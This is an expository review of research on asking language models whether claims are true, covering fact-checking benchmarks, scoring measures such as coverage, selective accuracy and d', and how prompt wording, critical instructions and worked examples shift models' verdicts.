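# Prompting language models to judge whether claims are true, and how far gains from model size and instruction tuning carry across subjects

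## What it means for a language model to judge a claim

A veracity judgement is a verdict on whether a claim is true, false or undecidable. Journalists at fact-checking organisations make these judgements by hand, and computer scientists have been trying to automate the work since the 2010s. Their early systems used one program to pick out sentences worth checking, another to fetch evidence, and a third, trained on thousands of labelled claims, to choose the verdict. Anyone can now ask a large language model directly whether a claim is true, without training the model further. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Truth* that users of the social network X now commonly ask the chatbot Grok this question.

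Studies of how well language models judge claims have reached mixed results, partly because researchers define the task differently. They include different material in the prompt and score the replies with different measures, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### One claim, asked four ways

In a campaign debate in July 2014, then-governor John Kitzhaber called Oregon "the most trade-dependent state in the nation". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, rated the claim False. Suppose someone now asks a language model to judge the claim.

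A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction to say whether the claim is true or false, followed by the claim itself, here Kitzhaber's sentence about Oregon. A few-shot prompt also contains a few worked examples before that claim, such as four other politicians' claims, each followed by the correct verdict. Either kind of prompt can be used with or without evidence. In the claim-only setting, the prompt gives the claim, sometimes with the speaker's name, and the model must rely on what it learned in training about the exports of American states. In the evidence-given setting, the prompt also includes documents or search results, such as a table of exports by state, so much of the task becomes reading comprehension.

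Published papers use "zero-shot" less consistently than this, so two figures with that label may describe quite different situations. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for prompts that give only the claim and its originator, yet some of the models tested this way could search the web. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses it for any test whose prompt contains no examples from its own benchmark, and its default prompt consisted of unrelated trivia questions.

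Evidence can make a model's judgments much more accurate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on the 500 development claims of AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. OpenAI's GPT-4o has an accuracy of 53.2% with no evidence, while InFact, a system that runs the same model over a store of saved web pages, has 72.4%. InFact is a full fact-checking system rather than a single prompt, so the documents may not account for all of the gap.

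Without evidence to consult, a model depends on its training. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, which will supply most of what the model knows about Oregon's exports. The pretrained model continues text well but follows requests unreliably. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks phrased as instructions with good responses. Developers usually add stages that optimise the model for human or AI preferences, as Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*. An influential view is that all the stages after pretraining add little knowledge and mainly teach format and style.

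The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. A claim about last month's trade figures lies beyond the cutoff of almost any model in use, so in the claim-only setting the model can only guess or abstain. With older claims, the risk is that the model has already seen the answer. PolitiFact's article on Kitzhaber has been on the web since 2014, so a model that rejects the claim may have memorised the ruling. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to guard against this in *AVeriTeC* by ordering their claims in time, since a model whose training data ends before the test period cannot have seen the answers. But their test claims end in December 2021, so this does not work for current models, which have later cutoffs.

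### Judging, recalling and answering

Judging a claim and recalling a fact are different abilities, but people often cite results on one as though they were results on the other. For example, Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A model judges this claim when it is given the sentence and accepts or rejects it, and recalls the fact when it is asked "Who received the award in 2010?" and has to produce the name. Random guessing is right half the time on the true-or-false version and almost never on the open question.

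In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has no instruction tuning, answered 59.2% of trivia questions correctly when it wrote the answers itself, at the setting with the least randomness. On a subset of the same collection, it got 80.4% right when choosing among four options. Part of that difference is luck, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and part comes from the scoring program, which marked many correct written answers as wrong. Even so, recognising an answer looks easier than producing it.

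The question about Sugeno comes from SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One hired trainer wrote each question and answer, a second answered it independently, and questions were kept only if the two agreed. The team estimated that about 3% of the reference answers are wrong, based on a third trainer's check of 1,000 questions. The trainers also kept only questions for which at least one of four OpenAI responses was wrong, so the set is harder than a random sample of facts.

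*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests recall on 6,000 questions across 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions and took the answers from authoritative sources. The questions are specialist; one that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

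Writing a truthful answer is also a different task from judging a claim. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you get seven years of bad luck. That reply does not show how the model would have answered if asked whether the superstition was true. A model tends to answer an open question with the most familiar continuation, which it may reject if asked to judge it. The benchmark's best-known result, that larger models of the time were less truthful, therefore does not show that they were worse at fact-checking, though people sometimes quote it that way.

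Lin and colleagues wrote the reference answers, with a supporting source for each question. Two outside researchers checked the answers separately and disagreed with 6% to 7% of them. The scoring also differs from that of a recall test, because an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be scored as perfectly truthful, so the benchmark also scores whether answers are informative.

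### Where the verdicts come from

Testing how well a model judges claims requires claims that someone has labelled with the correct verdict. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators turn sentences from Wikipedia into 185,445 short claims, altering many by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate step, the annotators used Wikipedia alone to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They followed guidelines for cases on which sensible people would differ. Under these guidelines, the preferred label for "Shakira is Canadian" was "not enough information", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. A model that answers "false" to this claim is therefore wrong only under the test's rules.

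The wording of manufactured claims can also reveal their labels. According to *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022), Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that negating words in FEVER claims are closely associated with the label "refuted". A system that saw only the claim could therefore do as well as one that read the evidence, even if it knew nothing about the subject. A good claim-only score on FEVER is weak evidence of knowledge unless the researchers have ruled out reliance on such wording.

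*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a set of 1,409 scientific claims. Annotators with scientific training wrote the claims from sentences in which one paper cites another. An expert wrote the negated versions, avoiding obvious words like "not" that could give away the label, and a system that saw only the claims did poorly. SciFact's labels record whether a particular abstract supports or refutes a claim. Wadden and colleagues say that judging the claim itself would take a systematic review by a team of experts. The labels therefore don't record the right answer when a model is asked, without the abstract, whether a claim is true.

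AVeriTeC uses 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations, rather than claims written for the dataset. Its labels include a fourth category for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which includes statements that are technically true but mislead by omission. Annotators laid out the evidence for each verdict as questions and sourced answers. A different annotator then judged the claim from those questions and answers alone. If the two still disagreed after a second attempt, the claim was dropped.

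Human agreement on all three sets is good but well short of complete. Kappa, the usual measure, is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.68 for FEVER, 0.75 for SciFact and 0.62 for AVeriTeC, though the teams used different versions of the formula. Schlichtkrull and colleagues got 0.50 on AVeriTeC with the FEVER version.

PolitiFact's ratings are the least mechanical of all. The six ratings are True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for statements that are both false and ridiculous. A writer recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides, according to Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013). The panel uses the information available at the time and places the burden of proof on the speaker. Adair acknowledges there that "reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim".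 Angie Drobnic Holan of PolitiFact told the American Press Institute that the editors sometimes disagree over whether a claim is, for example, half true or mostly true. In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), Adair, who founded the site, acknowledged that reducing a complex check to "Half True" is subjective, though less so than critics suppose. The names of the ratings are also a matter of choice. As late as 2011, PolitiFact used "Barely True" for the rating it now calls "Mostly False", with the same definition.

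A six-point scale is harder than true or false, partly because there are more ways to be wrong and partly because the ratings depend on editorial judgment. Choosing between Mostly True and Half True means deciding how much a missing detail matters, so a model can have every relevant fact right and still choose a rating one step away from the panel's. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims when the ratings were collapsed to true and false. On the full scale, it matched 47% of the Mostly True claims and 10% of the True ones.

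Qazi and colleagues instead kept only claims that fact-checkers had rated unambiguously true or false. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it also removes the claims that people find hardest, so a model will tend to look better on such a set than on the PolitiFact scale.

### Scoring verdicts and abstentions

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the label. It is easy to inflate when most claims share a label. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong, so 61% of AVeriTeC's development claims are labeled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61% on them, higher than GPT-4o's 53.2% without evidence.

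Macro-F1 guards against this by counting rare labels as much as common ones. Each label has a precision (P), the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and a recall (R), the share of claims with that label that the model labels correctly. (This "recall" is unrelated to recalling facts.) The label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels. On AVeriTeC's test set, where 62% of claims are refuted, the program that always prints "refuted" gets an F1 of 0.77 for that label and 0 for the other three, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

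Neither measure deals well with a model that declines to answer. Researchers have borrowed three further measures from work on classifiers that may abstain:

- Coverage is the share of claims on which the model gave a definite verdict. Qazi and colleagues call it the certainty rate.
- Selective accuracy is accuracy over only those claims.
- Abstention-friendly accuracy is the number of correct verdicts plus the number of abstentions, divided by the number of all claims.

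Suppose three models each receive 100 claims. Model A gives a verdict on 90 and gets 60 right. Model B gives a verdict on 40 and gets 36 right. Model C abstains every time.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all claims | 60% | 36% | 0% |
| Coverage | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy | 67% | 90% | undefined |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | 70% | 96% | 100% |

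Model C is useless, yet it has a perfect score on the last line. Abstention-friendly accuracy is 100% minus the share of claims on which the model gave a wrong verdict, so a model that abstains on every claim scores 100%. This may be the right measure where a confident error does serious harm, but it means little without coverage beside it.

Selective accuracy can favor a model that answered easier claims. Model B may have picked the 40 easiest claims, and model A might have got the same 36 right on those 40, so Qazi and colleagues also compared their models on the claims that all of them had answered. Coverage depends on what counts as a definite verdict. In their study, human annotators read the free-text replies and counted any containing "probably" or "partly" as abstentions, so a model that often hedges would show low coverage even if its hedged verdicts were right.

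Another approach is to penalize errors, as the recall tests do. AA-Omniscience subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions. Model A would score 30, model B 32 and model C 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Wei and colleagues discuss a general version in which each wrong answer loses p points. If p is 9, model A scores minus 210, while model B, which is right exactly nine times in ten when it answers, scores 0. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a mistake does, and the model's developers cannot settle that for every user.

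### Telling true from false, or just saying "false"

A model that gives a verdict on every claim can still raise its score by favoring the more common verdict, without getting any better at telling true claims from false ones. Qazi and colleagues drew their test set from a pool in which 125,215 of the 137,393 unambiguous claims were false. Calling all of those claims false would have been right 91% of the time. They reduced the imbalance when they sampled, and 59% of the 5,000 claims in the final set were false.

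Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two quantities here. Discrimination is how well verdicts separate true claims from false ones, whatever the model's general readiness to say "false". Response bias is that general readiness, a lean towards one verdict. To measure them, treat "false" as the signal. A hit is a false claim that the model calls false, and a false alarm is a true claim that the model calls false. If H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate, then

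d' = z(H) − z(FA)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that rejects true and false claims equally often has a d' of 0. Response bias has a companion formula, c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)), which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. With "false" as the signal, a positive c means reluctance to say "false" and a negative c means eagerness.

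In a second invented example, a model given a plain prompt catches 60% of false claims and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones. When someone rewrites the prompt to tell the model to be sceptical, it catches 77% of the false claims but also rejects 35% of the true ones. Discrimination barely changes, since d' is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 before the rewrite and 0.74 + 0.39, or 1.12 before rounding the parts, afterwards. However, c falls from +0.29 to −0.18, which means the model has gone from a bias towards answering "true" to a bias towards answering "false".

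What the experimenter would report depends on the claims in the test set.

| Share of false claims in the test set | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, sceptical prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 77% | +17 |
| 91% (as in the pool) | 62% | 76% | +14 |
| 59% (as in the final sample) | 68% | 72% | +4 |
| 50% | 70% | 71% | +1 |
| 0% | 80% | 65% | −15 |

A study of misinformation could easily test only false claims, and it would then show a 17-point gain. But the same prompt would make judgments less accurate for a reader who mostly checks true claims. The sceptical prompt would have been a real improvement if it had caught 77% of false claims while false alarms stayed at 20%. In that case d' would have risen to 1.58, and accuracy would have increased on every mixture that contained any false claims.

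Real models do differ in this way. Dong and colleagues studied a related decision, whether a model should call an outside tool. They found two small models with nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case), 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. They also point out that measured bias includes every tendency in the response, even a preference for the word "No", so reversing the question can change it. Laubrock notes, however, that bias shifts all verdicts in the same direction, so it cannot push discrimination below chance. If a model rejects true claims more often than false ones, d' is negative and the model is ranking the evidence backwards.

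The formula for d' assumes that the model's evidence for true and for false claims follows two bell curves of equal width. Cacioli tested the equal-width assumption on three models' confidence in their own trivia answers, and it failed in all 42 conditions. A d' computed from a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate is therefore an approximation. It is also noisy. With 100 true and 100 false claims, its standard error in the example above would be about 0.19, far too large to tell 1.09 from 1.12.

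## How the wording of a zero-shot prompt changes the verdict

The simplest way to have a model judge a claim is to paste it in and ask, "Is this true?" A longer prompt might add a page of instructions on how a professional would check the claim. Qazi and colleagues tried both prompts and two others on the same 5,000 claims.

### From one question to ten steps

The claims date from March 2009 to June 2023 and are in 47 languages, with published verdicts from 174 fact-checking organisations. The team tested nine models on them: three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, two models from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. (The "7B" in a name such as Llama-2-7B means seven billion parameters, the numerical values that a network learns in training.) The team ran every test in the claim-only setting.

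Three of the prompts imitated what an ordinary user might type. Each consisted of the claim and one question: "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" The team translated the question into the language of the claim, so a French claim came with "Est-ce vrai?" Two annotators then read a machine translation of each reply and marked it as true, false or other. They agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.84.

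The fourth prompt imitated a professional. It was a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It cast the model as a fact-checker for the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code of principles many such organisations follow, and it set out ten steps:

- Two steps concern the kind of claim: separate facts from opinions, and ask whether reliable sources could settle the claim and whether it fits established knowledge.
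- Three concern wording and logic: look for vague language and missing context, for fallacies and misleading rhetoric, and for correlations presented as causes.
- One concerns the credibility and possible motives of the source.
- Two concern numbers and dates: compare figures with official statistics or studies, and check whether the claim is out of date.
- Two concern handling: split a complex claim into separately checkable parts, and allow for errors of translation.

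The prompt also told the model to answer "True" or "False" only when "absolutely certain", to answer "Other" otherwise, and to give an explanation. The team ran o1-preview with only this prompt because of the cost.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often some models gave a definite verdict. The table shows each model's coverage, calculated from the number of definite verdicts it gave.

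| Model | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" | "True or false?" | Fact-checker prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67% | 65% | 74% | 88% |
| Llama-2-70B | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51% | 46% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |
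| o1-preview | not run | not run | not run | 72% |

There is little sign that asking "Is this false?" instead of "Is this true?" produces more "false" verdicts, even though chatbots often go along with what a user seems to think. Coverage changed by less than 8 points between the two questions, up in some models and down in others. Qazi and colleagues also found that the mix of errors, such as true claims called false and false claims called true, stayed much the same across prompts. Asking "True or false?" had more effect. It raised coverage in all three Llama-2 models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and moderately improved selective accuracy in most models. The team attributes this to the prompt naming both options, which steers the reply towards one of them.

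The fact-checker prompt gave the highest selective accuracy for every model. It also made the small models much more likely to give a verdict, even though it instructed them to do so only when certain. Mistral-7B abstained on more than half the claims when asked "Is this true?" but on 2% with the fact-checker prompt.

A small model can therefore make more mistakes with the better prompt. Suppose Llama-2-7B is right in 60% of its definite verdicts under both the first and fourth prompts. Its wrong verdicts would rise from 26% of all claims to 35% because it answers more often. To keep them at 26%, its selective accuracy would have to reach 71%. In the actual results, abstention-friendly accuracy fell for the smaller models, so their gains in selective accuracy did not make up for the extra verdicts. GPT-3.5's coverage instead dropped from 61% with "True or false?" to 37%.

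The ten steps may not be the only reason for the gain in selective accuracy, because the fact-checker prompt also differed from the others in other ways. It was in English whatever the language of the claim, it mentioned abstention as an option, and it made the model choose a label itself. A hedged reply such as "this is probably false" counted as an abstention with the other prompts, but here the model had to pick "False" or "Other".

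The models also could not carry out some of the steps. Without a search tool, for example, a model can compare a figure with official statistics only if it has memorized them. The sample output at the end of the prompt also puts the verdict before the explanation, so a model that followed it gave its verdict before writing out any of the steps. o1-preview is an exception because it reasons before it replies. An experiment that added only the ten steps would show how much they contribute.

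### Decisive small models and hesitant large ones

The differences between models were larger than most of the differences between prompts. Llama-2-7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, but only around 60% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o gave one on fewer than 40% of claims, and up to 89% of its verdicts were right. The next table converts these figures, and those for o1-preview, into approximate shares of all 5,000 claims.

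| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 4% | 62% |
| o1-preview | 61% | 12% | 28% |

Llama-2-7B gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o, which shows how misleading it can be to count abstentions as errors. But Llama-2-7B's selective accuracy was poor, about what it would have scored by always answering "false".

Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, a finding in psychology that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their ability, while skilled people underestimate theirs. They measured ability by selective accuracy and confidence by coverage. The pattern also appeared when they counted only the claims that every model had answered (333 to 846, depending on the prompt), so GPT-4o's higher accuracy does not come only from skipping hard claims.

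The comparison is less reliable for confidence, because coverage also depends on how a model has learned to phrase its replies. When the team asked Llama-2-70B whether a photo showed Brian Kemp, the governor of Georgia, posing with a man named Gregory McMichael, it replied that it could not access images. The annotators counted this as an abstention, as their guidelines required, but the reply doesn't show how sure the model was. Many fact-checked claims are about photos and videos. The guidelines also counted a reply that there was "no evidence" for a claim as "false", but a reply that the model was "not aware of any credible reports" as an abstention. A model trained to favour the second phrase will therefore look less confident than one trained to favour the first.

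Mistral-7B's coverage ranged from 40% to 98% depending on the prompt, even though its knowledge stayed the same. A capable model also need not be hesitant. o1-preview's selective accuracy was 84%, not significantly different from that of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but its coverage was about twice theirs. At November 2024 prices, o1-preview cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The results still show that changing the prompt can affect how often a model gives a verdict far more than it affects the model's accuracy, which complicates every later test of critical prompts.

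### Critical prompts tested only on false claims

In *Self-Critique Prompting with Large Language Models for Inductive Instructions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models to criticise a user's premises. They built a benchmark called INDUST from false claims, many of them real rumours from a Chinese fact-checking dataset, and presented the same claim in three forms. A model might be asked to say whether eating watermelon causes cancer, to explain why it does, or to write an email warning someone's mother about it.

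With no special prompt, ChatGPT was much better at judging rumours than at writing truthful answers about them. It correctly handled 91% of the direct questions, but only 32% of the questions that took the claim for granted and 5% of the writing tasks, all based on the same set of rumours.

Under the self-critique prompt, the model had to look for factual errors or harmful information in the request before responding, and reject the request if it found any. ChatGPT's score rose from 32% to 73% on the loaded questions and from 5% to 70% on the writing tasks, but only from 91% to 96% on direct questions. The prompt seems mainly to have made the model check premises it would otherwise have accepted, rather than check them more accurately. Splitting the critique and the response into two steps worked less well for ChatGPT, which scored 57% on the loaded questions and 37% on the writing tasks.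 Rewording the critique noticeably changed the scores on those two forms but made little difference on direct questions.

Another instance of ChatGPT, which was given evidence, did the scoring and agreed with a human annotator 85% of the time. A more serious limitation is that every premise in INDUST is false, so a model that rejected every request as mistaken would have scored very well.

The same limitation affects *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026), a more recent study of newer models. It tested them on 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real scientific study and misrepresents it. The model received each claim with either the full study or selected passages, and had to answer "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Enough Information".

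The team compared a short prompt with a detailed one. The detailed prompt asked the model to summarise the study's methods and findings, then work out what the claim asserted and whether it was causal. The model then had to find the parts of the study that supported the claim, contradicted it, or that the claim had "distorted or exaggerated". The justification came before the verdict in the output, unlike in the sample that Qazi and colleagues used, so any gain may be partly due to chain of thought. Each figure below is an average over three runs with the full study, and the arrow runs from the short prompt to the detailed one.

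| Model | "Incorrect" | "Not Enough Information" | "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.54% → 74.60% | 46.83% → 9.52% | 20.63% → 15.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.68% → 73.41% | 29.76% → 2.78% | 30.56% → 23.81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.84% → 44.58% | 45.63% → 15.66% | 32.14% → 38.55% |

In all three models, the detailed prompt mainly replaced abstentions with verdicts. GPT-5 called more than twice as many of the false claims "Incorrect" with the detailed prompt as with the short one, but 37 points of the 42-point rise came from a fall in "Not Enough Information" verdicts, and only about 5 came from claims it had previously accepted. With selected passages, "Incorrect" rose from 42% to 69% and "Correct" did not fall. Claude Opus 4.7, given the full study, accepted more of the false claims with the detailed prompt than with the short one.

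Some of this may be a matter of definition. The detailed prompt defined "Incorrect" as a claim that "misrepresents or contradicts the study's findings". If a claim turns one small trial into a general rule, a reasonable person could say that it misrepresents the study or that the study doesn't provide enough information, but the prompt's wording favours the first answer.

The test included no accurate claims, so its results can't show whether the detailed prompt made GPT-5 better at telling true claims from false ones or only more inclined to answer "Incorrect". Suppose GPT-5 would have called 5% of accurate claims "Incorrect" with the short prompt. If that rate had stayed at 5% with the detailed prompt, d' would have risen by about 1.1, a large gain in discrimination. If the rate had risen to 30%, d' would not have changed, and the whole effect would have been response bias.

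There is some evidence for bias. When Ghafoor and colleagues gave GPT-5 the claims without a study, it called 85% of them "Incorrect", more than when it had both the study and the detailed prompt. GPT-5 may have learned from its training data that the claims were false, or the data may have included published reviews of them. The question was also slightly different, since without a study there is nothing for the claim to misrepresent. But a model can clearly produce a high rate of "Incorrect" verdicts without carefully processing the evidence.

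The models' explanations, however, suggest that GPT-5 was doing more than rejecting claims automatically. The team broke each explanation into separate criticisms and compared these with what expert reviewers had written about the same claim. Only 19% of GPT-5's 158 criticisms matched an expert's, but the share rises to about 82% if it includes criticisms that were different but still grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient to justify the verdict. The checking was not very independent, though. The three tested models scored relevance and sufficiency, and one author, who knew which model had written each criticism, checked the grounding. Almost every study also has limitations, so a model told to look for distortions might produce equally good criticisms of an accurate claim.

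Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out a simple preference for "Incorrect" would take a set of correctly supported claims.

### A briefing on persuasion, tested on true and false claims

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did include true claims in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They wanted to help people and models judge claims too new for anyone to have checked. They aimed to teach the persuasive tactics used in misinformation, because these recur even when the facts are new.

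A "playbook" of persuasive strategies draws on 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, in 51 languages. GPT-4o listed the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers organised the results into 48 strategies and then 13 groups. The playbook describes the groups, how common each is and which ones go together. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear tended to occur together.

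The team tested five conditions:

- no briefing
- an accuracy reminder, which asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of the reader's knowledge
- the playbook alone
- a caution that persuasive language shows how a claim is communicated and not whether it is true
- the full briefing, which combined the playbook with the caution

The test set had 240 false claims written by GPT-4o and 40 true claims from news outlets and official sources. Both sets covered the same eight topics, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, before these events. It played 50 simulated American adults, one at a time, and rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

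Across all 280 claims, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims an average of 0.77 points higher than false ones with no briefing, and 2.06 points higher with the full briefing. With the full briefing, the average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and that of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The accuracy reminder left the gap at 0.77.

The researchers also asked each model what it was relying on for each false claim. The table covers the 40 true claims and only those false claims for which the model reported no factual basis, about 105 per model. It includes a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Like d', AUC measures discrimination, and lowering every rating by the same amount does not change it.

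| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true / false | AUC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true / false | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 / 3.75 | 0.601 | 5.26 / 4.38 | 0.680 |
| Accuracy reminder | 3.89 / 3.65 | 0.593 | 5.11 / 3.95 | 0.701 |
| Caution alone | 4.19 / 3.78 | 0.626 | 5.45 / 4.17 | 0.742 |
| Playbook alone | 4.20 / 2.90 | 0.767 | 4.82 / 4.38 | 0.602 |
| Full briefing | 4.69 / 3.03 | 0.777 | 5.40 / 3.44 | 0.812 |

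The accuracy reminder slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings of both true and false claims. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues had the model rate 2,000 claims, all of them false, and the reminder lowered its average rating by 0.17 points. Lower ratings are more accurate when every claim is false, but when the set includes true claims, the gain disappears for GPT-4o-mini and is small for Gemini.

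The playbook alone made GPT-4o-mini much better at separating true claims from false ones, but it made Gemini worse because Gemini's ratings fell for true claims and not for false ones. Gemini may have treated any persuasive wording as a sign of falsehood. Adding the caution reversed this decline and raised Gemini's AUC from 0.602 to 0.812. The caution also raised GPT-4o-mini's ratings of both true and false claims, but barely changed how the model ranked them.

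GPT-4o-mini's gap widened by 1.38 points on claims for which it reported no factual basis and by 1.19 points on claims where it had some general knowledge of the topic. An evaluator relies less on stylistic clues when it has the relevant facts.

Those clues may have been unusually reliable in this test. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims with guidance on the same persuasion strategies that the playbook describes, while the true claims are mostly plain statements of fact, such as the date of the Olympic opening ceremony or the number of electoral votes that Donald Trump won in 2024. Style was therefore a better guide to truth than it would be in ordinary political argument, where accurate claims can be emotional and false ones dry. In the two briefings that included the playbook, the model also had to name the strategies in a claim before rating it, and this extra step may account for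 part of the gain. The result was consistent across the 50 simulated adults, but it could differ on another set of claims, since this one had only 40 true claims and eight topics.

In a July 2026 experiment, 749 American adults each rated 20 of the claims, 7 true and 13 false, after one of the same five briefings. The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that participants called unfamiliar, and by 0.04 on familiar ones. The accuracy reminder widened the gap on unfamiliar topics by 0.07, which was also not significant. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, so there was no sign that the briefings made people cynical. About 15% of those assigned to the playbook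 or the full briefing dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so the people who remained in those two groups may have been more patient.

Of the critical instructions covered here, the full briefing has the clearest evidence of better discrimination. It raised AUC in both models on a set that penalized wrongly doubting true claims. But both models were small and another model wrote the falsehoods, so it is too early to expect the same gain on claims that people make. The caution alone brought smaller gains. The ten-step prompt improved selective accuracy on a mixture of true and false claims, but nobody has separated the effect of its steps from that of its other features. The self-critique prompt and the detailed scientific prompt have been tested only on false claims, so their effect on discrimination is unknown.

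## What worked examples in the prompt add

A critical prompt tells a model how to judge a claim, while a few-shot prompt also includes worked examples. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) uses a few-shot prompt for claims from fact-checking websites in 25 languages. The prompt starts with a sentence that briefly defines seven labels. Seven worked examples follow, one per label, each with a claim, some search snippets and the correct label. One is a German claim, labelled "false", that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so must have come from a laboratory. The prompt ends with the new claim, its snippets and the word "Label:" for the model to complete.

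### What an example can convey

The output format is the simplest thing these examples convey. After seven entries that each end in a label, the most likely continuation is another label, so a program can score the reply without anyone interpreting it.

Examples can also show what the labels mean. The prompt defines "mostly true" as "mainly correct with minor issues", which leaves open how minor the issues must be. The example for that label helps a little. It is a claim by Mauricio Macri, then president of Argentina, that average internet speed had tripled since 2015. But one example cannot settle many cases, and some examples are puzzling. The one for "complicated/hard to categorise" is a Brazilian claim that a training programme had a dropout rate of 80%. Its snippets include the figure 80.26%, and nothing in the prompt explains why the label isn't "true".

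If the examples show the steps as well as the answers, the model can imitate a procedure, such as splitting a claim into parts. An example may also happen to contain a relevant fact. For instance, an example that listed each state's exports would help in checking Kitzhaber's claim about Oregon's trade.

The German coronavirus claim would not help a model judge the claim about Oregon's exports. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model that never learned how Oregon's exports compare with other states' can copy the format perfectly and still be guessing.

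### How examples tilt the verdict

Examples can also influence a model in ways the prompt's author did not intend. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative. With one negative example followed by one positive one, a small version of the model was right 88.5% of the time. Swapping the two examples lowered accuracy to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

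They traced much of this instability to two biases. The model tended to predict the label that was more common in the examples, and also the label of the examples nearest the end of the prompt. The second bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, although only half were. It also tended to predict label names that are common in ordinary text. When sorting articles by topic, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the two were equally common in the test.

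If the same tendencies affect veracity judgements, a prompt built from typical fact-checks, most of which find the claim false, will make the model more likely to answer "false". This response bias can hide a good ability to tell true claims from false ones. With one of the film-review prompts, GPT-3 repeatedly labelled negative reviews positive, but its accuracy would have been 94% if the probability threshold for "positive" had been 68% instead of 50%.

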